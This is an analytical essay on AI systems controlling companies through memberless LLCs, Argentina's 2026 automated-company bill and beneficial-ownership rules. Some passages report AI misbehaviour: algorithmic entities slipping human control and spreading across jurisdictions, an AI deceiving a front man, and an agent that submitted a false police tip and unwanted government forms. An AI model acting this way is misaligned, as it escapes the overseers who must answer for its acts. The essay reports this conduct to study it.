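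An LLC's owners are legally called members, so a memberless LLC has no owner who could overrule the AI system. The company's own rules make the system's decisions count as the company's decisions.

A legislature could also create a legal form for AI. The European Parliament once suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for any damage they cause. The European Commission did not take up the idea.

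### Bayern's memberless company

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, defends a method that he first published in 2014. It has four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The LLC adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that sets its internal rules. The agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular software system decides.
3. The founder transfers the system's hardware and any intellectual property in it to the company.
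4. The founder withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

The company is already a legal person, and the software controls its actions without becoming a legal person itself. Bayern leaves constitutional rights such as free speech out of his argument.

The system need not be intelligent, as long as a court could verify what it had decided. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of an online storage service that follows fixed rules to take payment in cryptocurrency, rent space from large providers and return customers' files. Its other example is a digital archive whose founder wants it to last for ever and does not trust people to run it.

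The company would still have to obey the law, and a state could regulate it, sue it or try to dissolve it. If somebody sued the company and nobody answered, it would lose by default. Bayern suggests that the founder could hire a lawyer in advance with authority only to defend the company in court.

The first and third steps are routine. One possible objection to the second is that a promise to do whatever software decides is too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce vaguer agreements, and that the founder can make this one as precise as necessary. Most of the dispute is about the founder's withdrawal.

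### Would a court accept it?

Many American statutes dissolve an LLC that has no members. A uniform act that several states have used as a model does so after 90 consecutive days without members. New York's statute allows 180 days, or another period set in the operating agreement.

Bayern argues that the 90-day limit is only a default rule that founders can change. The uniform act lists the dissolution rules that founders cannot change, and the 90-day limit is not among them. An operating agreement could therefore set a much longer period.

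This is his best argument from the text, but it fits poorly with the rule's purpose. New York's grace period gives the last member's legal representative, such as an executor, time to bring in a new member. A judge could accept that founders may extend the time for finding a replacement without accepting that they may remove the requirement to find one.

Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, argued in the Nevada Law Journal that courts would not recognise a memberless LLC. According to Bayern, Scherer relies heavily on definitions. New York's statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC.

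Bayern reasonably replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute allows an LLC to exist without members for 180 days. The definition can therefore hardly settle whether a longer period is lawful. Scherer also points out that the uniform act recognises only member-managed and manager-managed companies. But the act defines a member-managed company as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so a company with neither members nor managers technically counts as member-managed.

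New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her". In an earlier version of his case, Scherer took this as a strong sign that managers must be human. This argument fails because companies have managed other companies in New York for decades. In the later article, he treated the pronouns only as evidence of what legislators had in mind.

Bayern also points out that memberless companies already exist. Virginia lets a founder form an LLC before it has any members and sets no default time limit for finding some. The uniform act allows this too, because its drafters wanted to permit shelf companies, which a provider forms in advance and keeps until a customer wants one. Bayern concedes that a company waiting for a buyer differs from one that trades on its own. The example refutes the claim that an LLC without members is legally inconceivable, but it is little evidence of whether legislators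 would tolerate one that is never meant to have any.

Even if the company did dissolve, it would not cease to exist at once. A dissolved LLC can still sue, be sued and sell its property while its affairs are wound up. This may take years, and whoever does it need not be a member. Scherer quoted a 1934 New York ruling that dissolution means a corporation's "utter extinction", but the state's highest court reversed that ruling the next year. However, a company in this phase is supposed to pay its debts and close, so software might control the winding up but would have no general licence to start new ventures.

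Bayern thinks the technical objections reflect a feeling that the idea is too absurd for a court to accept. He answers that judges would meet it in a concrete case, probably long after the founder had left. Suppose a robot's company buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out and sue eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. It is not obvious what harm they have suffered, or who should get the house if they win. If the company were an online service, it might by then have completed millions of transactions that nobody wants to undo.

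The example shows why a court would hesitate to cancel past deals, but not that it would let the company carry on. A judge could leave the purchase standing but order the company to wind up and sell its assets. The neighbours may have no right to bring such a case, but a state government could.

Bayern's history is more persuasive. In 1938 a legal scholar wrote that hardly any statute expressly allowed a company with a single owner, and such companies are now common. Courts have often tolerated structures that legislators never planned. On the text alone, Bayern's argument is somewhat stronger, although readers get most of these objections from his own account of them. It is harder to predict how judges would rule. They may care more than he expects about whether anyone would answer for an AI-controlled company's conduct, and Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, considers such companies dangerous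 enough that lawmakers should stop them.

### If one court says no

Bayern offers two other designs that would leave software in charge without relying on a memberless company.

In one arrangement, the founder forms two LLCs, makes each a member of the other and then withdraws from both. Each company still has a member, so a rule that dissolves memberless companies would not apply. American corporate law stops shares held in such a loop from voting, because managers could use them to entrench themselves, but the typical LLC statute has no such ban.

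The other design keeps human members but makes them powerless. Bayern imagines a company with 1,000 members scattered around the country, whose operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. Any 11 members could therefore block a change, and the founder pays 20 to promise that they always will. In a simpler version, four members who all want the software in charge agree that only a unanimous vote can interfere with it. Courts can dissolve a deadlocked company if a member asks, but Bayern notes that they rarely do.

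He adds that one willing state would be enough, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about how it is governed. Delaware's supreme court called this principle well established in 2005. If Virginia's courts accepted memberless companies, for instance, a court in Ohio would be unlikely to ask who had voted for a decision. States that compete for registrations might welcome such companies.

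This kind of recognition determines who may act for the company, but it does not require a bank to accept the company as a customer. Banks follow the identification rules of the country where they operate, and a foreign government can require any company that wants to do business in its country to name an owner, wherever the company was formed.

Finally, Bayern argues that nobody could stop such companies even if courts refused to recognise them. Operating agreements are private, and the state usually receives little more than a company's name, its address and its registered agent. A founder could also lie about who the members are. The prediction may be right, but being hard to detect does not make the structure lawful, just as anonymous companies were not legitimate merely because they were easy to get.

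### Germany, Switzerland, Britain and Wyoming

Most other countries give founders less freedom than American LLC statutes do. In Germany, scholars have argued since 1915 about whether a GmbH (limited company) can exist without members. A GmbH can lose its members by accident, for example if the only owner dies and leaves the shares to the company itself. Bayern and colleagues report that some scholars think such a company is impossible and others think it could last indefinitely. The prevailing opinion is that it can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves.

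One traditional objection to companies without members is that they have nobody to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues reply that this objection is much weaker if software can make those decisions. But German law requires a GmbH's managing director to be human, so even a GmbH that survived without an owner would need a person to sign for it.

A Swiss foundation needs a governing board, and a public authority usually supervises it, so it may be less suited to an autonomous system than its lack of members suggests. Britain requires every company to have at least one human director. A British limited liability partnership has members instead of directors, and all of them can be companies. This is one reason Bayern and colleagues consider partnerships as well as companies in Britain.

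Some American states have written laws for businesses run partly by software. A 2018 Vermont law lets an LLC use blockchain technology, a shared digital ledger, for all or part of its governance. Wyoming passed a law in 2021 on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that put their rules into software on a blockchain and usually let holders of digital tokens vote. A Wyoming DAO is a kind of LLC, and its name must show that it is a DAO. Its founders can choose to have an algorithm manage it, provided that somebody can update the underlying software.

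The Wyoming law lets software replace a company's managers, but it still requires at least one member, or owner. This requirement may help an investigator less than it seems to, because the members of a DAO can be thousands of token holders who know each other only by strings of characters.

### Argentina's "non-human corporation"

Argentina's current company law recognises only companies with persons behind them, either humans or other companies that humans represent, according to El Cronista, an Argentine business newspaper. On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 law.

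The bill creates a category called the automated company, which the English-language press calls a "non-human corporation". *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval, describes this as a company that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents without needing employees. It would have to include the word "Automated" in its name. The bill also creates a separate form for DAOs, with rules for blockchains and for smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out automatically.

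Most shell companies already have no employees, but that is very different from having no owner. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that the Argentine bill also makes human shareholders optional.

Even so, the original bill required some human involvement. Stanciuc, citing legal analyses of the draft, reports that the DAO, the most autonomous form on offer, would need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation. An injured customer would have had a person to sue over those early obligations, but not necessarily over what the software did years later.

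Two less publicised parts of the bill could matter more for anonymous companies. Marval reports that single-member companies could own other single-member companies, which would make it easy to build a chain of companies with one named owner each. Public registries also could not issue rules that restrict or add conditions to what the law allows. So a registry that saw automated companies being used to hide owners might be unable to demand more information on its own authority.

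Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June. He argued that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Senators and experts were less confident. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) lists concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs.

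Liability has drawn the most attention. An article in the legal newspaper Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) says the most delicate point is how to attribute intention and responsibility, and how to prove anything, when a business has no human operators. Fraud, for example, normally requires somebody who meant to deceive. Civil society groups objected to the whole company law reform because it "dilutes who the real owner is", as FARN's *El Senado de remate* (2026) puts it. They also oppose the government's wider programme, but the provisions on chains of companies and on registries give this complaint some substance. The senate of Corrientes province raised a constitutional concern in *Resolución Nº 14*, which asks for respect for powers that the provinces never gave up to the national government.

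The bill stalled and returned to committee on 11 August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). Nine days later the government gave up the bill's most radical feature. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the ruling party's senators, announced that the new text would require a responsible person for every automated company (El Día, *Reformar las reformas*, 2026). El Día concludes that this rules out a fully automated company with no human participation.

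That conclusion depends on what "person" means. Bullrich spoke of making physical persons responsible, but she also said that the management body would need at least one legal person able to control the automated systems. A legal person can be another company. If the final text allows this, investigators would have to find out who controls that company, a familiar problem with chains of companies. Requiring a named human being would solve more of the problem, although a nominee could still fill the post.

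A separate bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, is more explicit. The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* would also allow automated companies and DAOs and register companies within 24 hours, but it combines this with human responsibility and the identification of real owners. A country can therefore let software run companies and still require those companies to identify their real owners.

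In late September the government's proposal was still a bill. ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reports that experts interviewed by the news agency EFE called it a leap into the void that would make Argentina a "laboratory of artificial impunity". EFE also describes the bill as giving legal personality to AI, but Marval's summary supports a narrower reading, in which the company is the legal person and the AI runs it. The criticism about impunity applies best to the original text and would be much weaker if the promised amendment named a human being.

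### Who would the beneficial owner be?

The FATF defines a beneficial owner as the human being who "ultimately owns or controls" a customer, or on whose behalf a transaction takes place. An AI system cannot qualify, however much it controls. The definition does not assume that this person is easy to find, so the FATF tells banks and providers to look in a fixed order:

1. They look for anyone with a controlling share of the ownership. Many countries set a threshold, such as 25 percent.
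2. If that produces nobody, or leaves doubt, they look for anyone who controls the company by other means.
3. If they still have nobody, they identify the human being who holds the position of senior managing official.

The next table applies these steps to the arrangements described above.

| Company | Controlling share | Control by other means | Senior manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human owns it and an AI runs it | The owner | Anyone who secretly instructs the owner | Not needed |
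| Memberless LLC | Nobody | Anyone who can still change the system | Possibly nobody |
| Two LLCs that own each other | Nobody, since the chain runs in a circle | Anyone who can still change either system | Possibly nobody |
| LLC with 1,000 powerless members | Nobody above the threshold | Perhaps whoever arranged the blocking votes | Possibly nobody |
| Argentine DAO, original bill | Possibly nobody | Anyone who can still change the system | Perhaps the human legal representative |

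A human who owns a company run by an AI remains its beneficial owner even if he has not made a decision for years, because the test for beneficial ownership covers ownership as well as control.

Ownership thresholds can miss people when shares are spread out. In Bayern's company with four equal members, each holds exactly 25 percent. The British test requires more than 25 percent, so none would count as an owner through shares alone. But each could veto any attempt to overrule the software, and so might count through influence over key decisions.

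Who counts as the beneficial owner of a memberless company depends on what "control by other means" covers. Several people may have some power over an AI system that runs such a company: the person who wrote its instructions, the person who holds the password that can change them, the person who pays for its computers, and the developer of the underlying model, who could withdraw it. Treating all of them as beneficial owners would make the term useless. A developer whose model runs 10,000 companies does not control each of them, just as a landlord does not control every business that rents an office.

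The most sensible candidate for beneficial owner is whoever can change the system's goals or redirect its money, because that person has the power a controlling shareholder would normally have. Anyone who regularly receives the profits should also be considered, since the FATF's definition includes people on whose behalf a transaction takes place. A founder who wrote the original instructions but cannot alter them is a harder case, because his choices still shape everything the company does even though he no longer controls it.

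If the founder has given up control and nobody takes the profits, no person meets the definition of a beneficial owner. A senior manager is then named instead, but that doesn't make the manager the owner. A human representative whose only job is to sign what the software decides would be in much the same position as the Auckland director of SP Trading. The representative would be more useful if the law gave her real duties, such as supervising the system and keeping its records, and the power to stop it, because she would then have some of the control her title implies.

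A memberless LLC does not need a human manager either, so all three steps could fail. On paper, the FATF's rules cover this case, because a bank that cannot complete its checks on a customer should not open the account. Under a strict reading, an honest company that nobody controls would have to appoint a responsible human or go without a bank account.

A government could instead amend the definition of a beneficial owner to include AI systems. The register would then have no blank entries, but the police would still lack a person to charge. Under proposals to register or identify AI agents, investigators could learn which system made a decision, but they would still need to establish who is answerable for it.

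The harder problem is proving that a founder has truly given up control, because the company looks exactly like one whose founder has kept a password, and the two may have identical operating agreements. Criminals would have an obvious reason to claim that nobody is in charge. An investigator who accepts this claim from the papers alone would be making the same mistake as one who stops at a nominee, so the company should have to show who can change its software and where its money goes.

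## What do the experiments imply for companies controlled by AI?

An AI system could probably get email offers to form a company about as often as the researchers' invented customers did, although nobody appears to have published a test with an AI system as the customer. Stricter identity checks would hinder an AI system acting alone, but they would not show whether an AI controls a company. The checks require a person, and an AI system with a human helper can supply one.

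### LoPucki's four features of company law

*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) cites the shell-company experiments as evidence that AI systems could easily obtain companies. The paper is about algorithmic entities, which are companies or other legal entities in which software makes every decision and humans can no longer change the software. This definition excludes companies whose owners can overrule the AI system.

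The law treats software as property, so a program cannot sign a lease, open a bank account or sue anyone in its own name, though it might extort money online. It could pretend to be human, but that would be fraud, and business partners would eventually expect to meet the same person more than once. A company gives the program a lawful identity, and different employees can speak for a company at different times without surprising anyone.

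LoPucki argues that four features of company law make this dangerous:

1. Software can lawfully have sole control of most kinds of company in most countries.
2. A company can switch to the law of another state or country quickly, without moving its business.
3. Governments, especially in the United States, cannot tell who controls the companies they register, so they cannot tell which ones have no human controller.
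4. Governments compete to sell registrations, so a government that tightened its rules would mostly drive customers elsewhere.

The third feature matters most, because a ban on algorithmic entities would achieve little if officials could not find them.

LoPucki tested part of the argument by forming a Delaware corporation whose founding document stated that it would have no board of directors and that another company would manage it. Delaware registered it, later accepted an annual tax report that named no director, and still listed the corporation as in good standing in August 2017. The registry therefore did not insist on a human manager, but since LoPucki was behind this company, the test doesn't show that a court would uphold one with no human behind it.

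The evidence on whether companies can switch the law that governs them is also limited. LoPucki found that only China and Japan meaningfully restricted switching, but he surveyed just eight jurisdictions, a small basis for a conclusion about most of the world.

He uses Sharman's first test and the worldwide experiment to support the third feature. He concludes from them that neither criminals nor algorithmic entities would have much trouble finding a willing provider. His summary makes the providers look slightly worse than they were, because he describes the emails as requests for anonymous incorporation, although nearly all the customers asked which identity documents they would need.

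LoPucki then argues that the providers are "merely a convenience", since a founder can file papers directly with a government that asks for even less. If he is right, the experiments understate how easily an AI system could get a company, and requiring every provider to demand a passport would change little. His argument was strong for the United States in 2018, but it is weaker where the registry itself checks identity, as Britain's now does for directors, because a founder cannot avoid that check by filing directly.

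### Replies to the argument

Bayern, who devised the memberless company, sees little new danger in it because an AI system can already do almost everything a company can if one person or company will act for it. The people who run a company can also leave as many decisions to software as they like.

LoPucki answers that removing the human makes three differences. Software may lack the sympathy that would stop even a callous owner at some point. Police cannot jail it, and friends and relatives cannot shame it. It can also copy itself into new companies, whereas a human who wants more companies must recruit other people to run them or run them all himself. Running them all himself gives a court a reason to treat them as one company.

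The history of shell companies makes the last two differences look smaller. The threat of prison deters only owners the police can find, and investigators took three and a half years to identify the owners of SP Trading, the company in the 2009 arms flight. People have also formed companies in large numbers without AI. SP Trading's sole shareholder held the shares of 1,089 New Zealand companies. The argument about sympathy depends on how developers train future systems, and the experiments offer no evidence about that.

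LoPucki gives an example of how a system could defeat a ban by having companies in several places. Suppose that ten governments each have a 90 percent chance of banning algorithmic entities. If a system had a company in each place, an average of one company would survive. If the decisions were independent, the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. But governments often copy each other or act under the same outside pressure. The average would still be one, but several companies would survive in some cases and none in most, so the system would be less likely to survive.

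The worldwide experiment also counts against LoPucki's view that governments will compete until no meaningful regulation is left. He cites Delaware's last place among American states, but his summary of the experiment does not mention the tax havens. They also compete for foreign customers, yet their providers were much stricter than those in OECD countries. Competition better explains why the American states were lax, because they did not face outside pressure comparable to that on the tax havens.

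In 2018, LoPucki thought a federal law on disclosing owners had little chance in the United States, and he quoted an estimate of 1 percent for an earlier bill. Congress passed such a law less than three years later, but the Treasury has since exempted almost every company it covered, so his forecast has held up better than it first seemed it would. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, writes that ownership rules in the United States and the European Union have "partially addressed" LoPucki's concerns, but this was already out of date for the United States.

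A different objection is that LoPucki should worry about humans rather than AI systems. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) warns that giving AI systems legal personality could let humans "hide behind synthetic fronts", and adds that AI can take part in commerce without it. This warning fits the known cases of misuse, in which people hid behind companies. LoPucki himself describes a similar danger, in which a founder could give a system a general goal, such as making money, and surrender control. If the system later committed a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder had intended it.

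### From a human stranger to an AI customer

The experiments measured only part of what an AI system would need to do to get a working company. Conclusions about the rest are inferences, and some are much safer than others.

| Claim | Measured or inferred? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger can get an offer by email without identification | Measured | About one email in 10 to 12 succeeded, in 2011–12 and again in 2020–21 |
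| An AI system would get similar offers | Inferred, fairly safely | Providers saw only the text of an email |
| Sending thousands of emails would add little to the chance of getting one company | Inferred by calculation | A few dozen emails nearly always suffice |
| Full compliance by providers would not reveal an AI controller | Inferred from the rule | The rule asks for a human being's identity |
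| An offer leads to a usable company | Measured in very few cases | Sharman completed three purchases |
| An AI system needs an anonymous company | Not shown | A named owner can let it run an ordinary one |

Providers in the worldwide experiment could not tell whether the sender was a consultant from Norway or a professor in Utah, so they probably could not have told that the sender was software either. This inference is less safe for today than for 2011. The last round of ordinary emails ended in 2021, and providers who now receive a lot of machine-written mail may have become warier of strangers. Some may also require a phone or video call before forming a company.

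The ability to send many emails gives an AI system little advantage, because a person can send enough to get an offer. If each email independently has an 8.4 percent chance of success, 50 emails give about a 99 percent chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.916⁵⁰). Sending 5,000 would add about one percentage point. Replies are not independent in practice, but even a customer who needed several times as many emails could write them in a few days.

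Sending many emails would matter more to somebody who wanted hundreds of companies. At the average rate, one email to each of the 3,773 providers on the first list would have brought about 330 offers. But at the prices Sharman found, 330 companies would have cost between about $260,000 and $1 million, before any yearly fees. Money is the main limit for a buyer on that scale, and AI removes that limit only if the system can earn or steal enough.

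Even if every provider met the standard, an AI system could still control a company through a person who sent a certified copy of his genuine passport. That person might have agreed to own the company on the system's behalf, or the system might have deceived him, for example into believing that an ordinary business had hired him.

The passport would still give the police somebody to question. LoPucki points out that if every company had to name its beneficial owner, an algorithmic entity would have to admit that it had none or name a false one. Investigators could then ask whether the named person plausibly ran the business. LoPucki cites the World Bank study that Sharman co-wrote, in which investigators reported that front men usually confess once the police arrive. A confession helps most if the front man knows whom he is working for. Someone who only received emailed instructions may have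 as little to tell as the Auckland director in the arms case.

An offer from a provider is also only the first step. The customer has to pay, and even the laxest providers in Sharman's first test wanted card details, which can be traced to a person. Getting a bank account is another obstacle, since most banks in the later study did not answer the researchers' emails. The company then has to submit tax reports and yearly filings. LoPucki's Delaware corporation suggests that filings may be the weakest of these obstacles, at least where a registry accepts incomplete forms. All of them are much harder for an AI system with no money and no human helper than for one whose owner pays the bills.

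Many AI systems could control a company without secrecy. An owner can register a company under his own name, connect an AI system to its accounts and stop paying attention. He would pass every identity check by answering truthfully. The system could then hire, buy and sue through a legal person, which is what LoPucki fears, although the owner could still intervene. Anonymity is useful only when nobody is willing to be named, or when the person who set up the system wants to escape blame. The experiments are directly relevant to those cases but hardly relevant to AI-controlled companies with a named owner, which are probably more common.

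### What a test with an AI agent would add

A new experiment could check the inference about AI customers by randomly assigning providers to receive emails written by either a person or an AI agent. It could also vary whether the customer disclosed that an AI system would run the company. That version would need little deception, because a real human owner could make the request truthfully. It would also test whether providers care who will make the company's decisions, which none of the earlier experiments did.

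The researchers would have to control the agent closely, because the earlier researchers always stopped before signing anything in a false name, and an agent might not. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, describes unintended actions by AI models on real websites, some run by American government agencies. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, and in a separate case it submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping beforehand.

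These cases are evidence that an unsupervised agent can submit an official form that nobody wanted it to submit, but not that it could form a company or pass an identity check. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, and the police website marked the tip as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions for that test banned creating accounts and entering personal data but did not rule out submitting forms. An agent that obeyed those bans could hardly have registered a company.

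### Tying an AI system's actions to a human

LoPucki thinks preventing or controlling algorithmic entities would take four legal changes: direct regulation of the most capable AI, a ban on algorithmic control of companies, disclosure of every company's beneficial owner, and automatic tracing of money across borders. He doubts governments will make these changes in time, because governments that sell company registrations would resist. Other scholars would accept companies run by AI and try to make sure that a human is responsible for them.

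Arbel, Goldstein and Salib make the most developed of these proposals in *How to Count AIs*, a 2026 law article. They distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity, which they compare to the Know Your Customer rules in finance, connects each action by an AI system to a human responsible for it. Thick identity separates one AI agent from another, so that the law can penalize the agent that caused the harm.

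Their opening story shows why both are difficult. A man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant launches 17 copies of itself and consults systems from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the systems no longer exist, and none of the others accepts responsibility. The man approved the task but did not know how the systems would carry it out.

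Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a new legal form for companies that humans own and AI systems run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each would have its own secure digital certificate, and no action would legally count as the A-corp's without it. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other systems. Because the law would require identifiable human owners, anyone harmed by a certified action could trace it to a person, who would be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

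Thick identity is supposed to emerge from the A-corp's property. AI systems need resources to pursue their goals, so those in charge of an A-corp would have a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. The authors expect that each A-corp would eventually behave like a single agent with consistent goals, and that a fine would change its behaviour. LoPucki considers it impossible to deter an algorithmic entity from its goals, but he allows that it might be deterred from a particular way of pursuing them, which is all a fine needs to do. The prediction that groups of AI agents would sort themselves in this way is untested.

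The shell-company experiments expose a weakness in the thin part of the plan. The certificate would link an action to an A-corp, but linking the A-corp to its owner would still depend on somebody checking who the owner is, which many providers and banks failed to do. If the registered owner were a nominee, the certificate would link the A-corp's actions to the nominee rather than the real owner. An AI system with a human helper could also use an ordinary company instead of an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough and consider making the form compulsory, but a mandate would need inspectors who could recognise an AI-run company that had not registered as an A-corp.

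Brensing proposes a two-tier structure under existing company law. An AI system would run an operating company, which could own assets and sign contracts. A holding company would own and direct the operating company, and the human controlling the holding company could veto decisions and shut the system down. The operating company would keep secure logs, publish quarterly reports and undergo yearly audits. Breaking criminal law or straying from its stated purpose would suspend the system's independence. Brensing describes a pilot with a Cypriot company as under development, so there are no results yet.

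This plan has a clear advantage over the memberless company, because somebody keeps the power to intervene. But an owner who never uses a veto provides little control. Brensing criticises current law for assigning responsibility to people in an "increasingly *formal* sense", detached from who actually decides, and the responsibility of the human at the top of his structure could become just as formal. He replies that courts can hold the people behind a company liable if they use it to evade the law. But courts would first have to find such abuse, and inattention alone might not qualify.

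A company that owns another company is also a familiar way to hide an owner. Two tiers would help investigators only if the register named the human at the top and somebody had verified that name. Another concern is that Brensing's company plans to spend half its profits on research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including advocacy for the possible recognition of artificial entities. LoPucki warned that AI-run companies might spend money to influence the laws that govern them. Brensing's company would do this openly, which is better than secretly, but its auditors should not treat the spending as neutral.

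### Registers and repeated tests

Both proposals depend on a register that can be trusted. Britain's identity checks would stop an AI system from becoming the director of a new company without a human helper, but they would not detect a human director who takes instructions from software. To detect that, a registry would have to ask who can change or stop the software, and check some of the answers. Checking every company would be expensive and would mostly burden honest owners, so it makes more sense to inspect companies with a warning sign, such as a director who holds hundreds of directorships.

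One country can achieve only so much because, as LoPucki points out, companies can switch to another country's laws. A strict register covers only the companies formed in that country, but foreign companies can often do business there too. Governments could narrow this gap by requiring foreign companies to identify a responsible human before they open a local account or buy property. Outside pressure could also change the rules where such companies are formed, as it probably did in the tax havens.

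Mystery shopping could show whether these measures work. A regulator or research team could repeat the same approaches every year or two, with human and AI customers, and publish only totals. Following the same providers over time, which the two earlier rounds did not do, would help. An independent body could hold the firms' names in strict confidence, which would protect the firms and still allow later comparisons.

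Smaller improvements take more emails to detect. If 10 percent of emails currently lead to an offer without identification, an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 5 percent at statistical significance would require about 430 emails in each round. For a fall to 8 percent, it would require about 3,200. A worldwide test could detect either fall, but most countries have too few providers for a national test to detect the smaller one.

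Researchers would also need to record more than whether a provider asked for a passport. They could record whether it asked who would run the company and whether the registry later stopped the application. Otherwise, a provider that accepted a nominee's certified passport for a company controlled by an AI system would get the highest mark.
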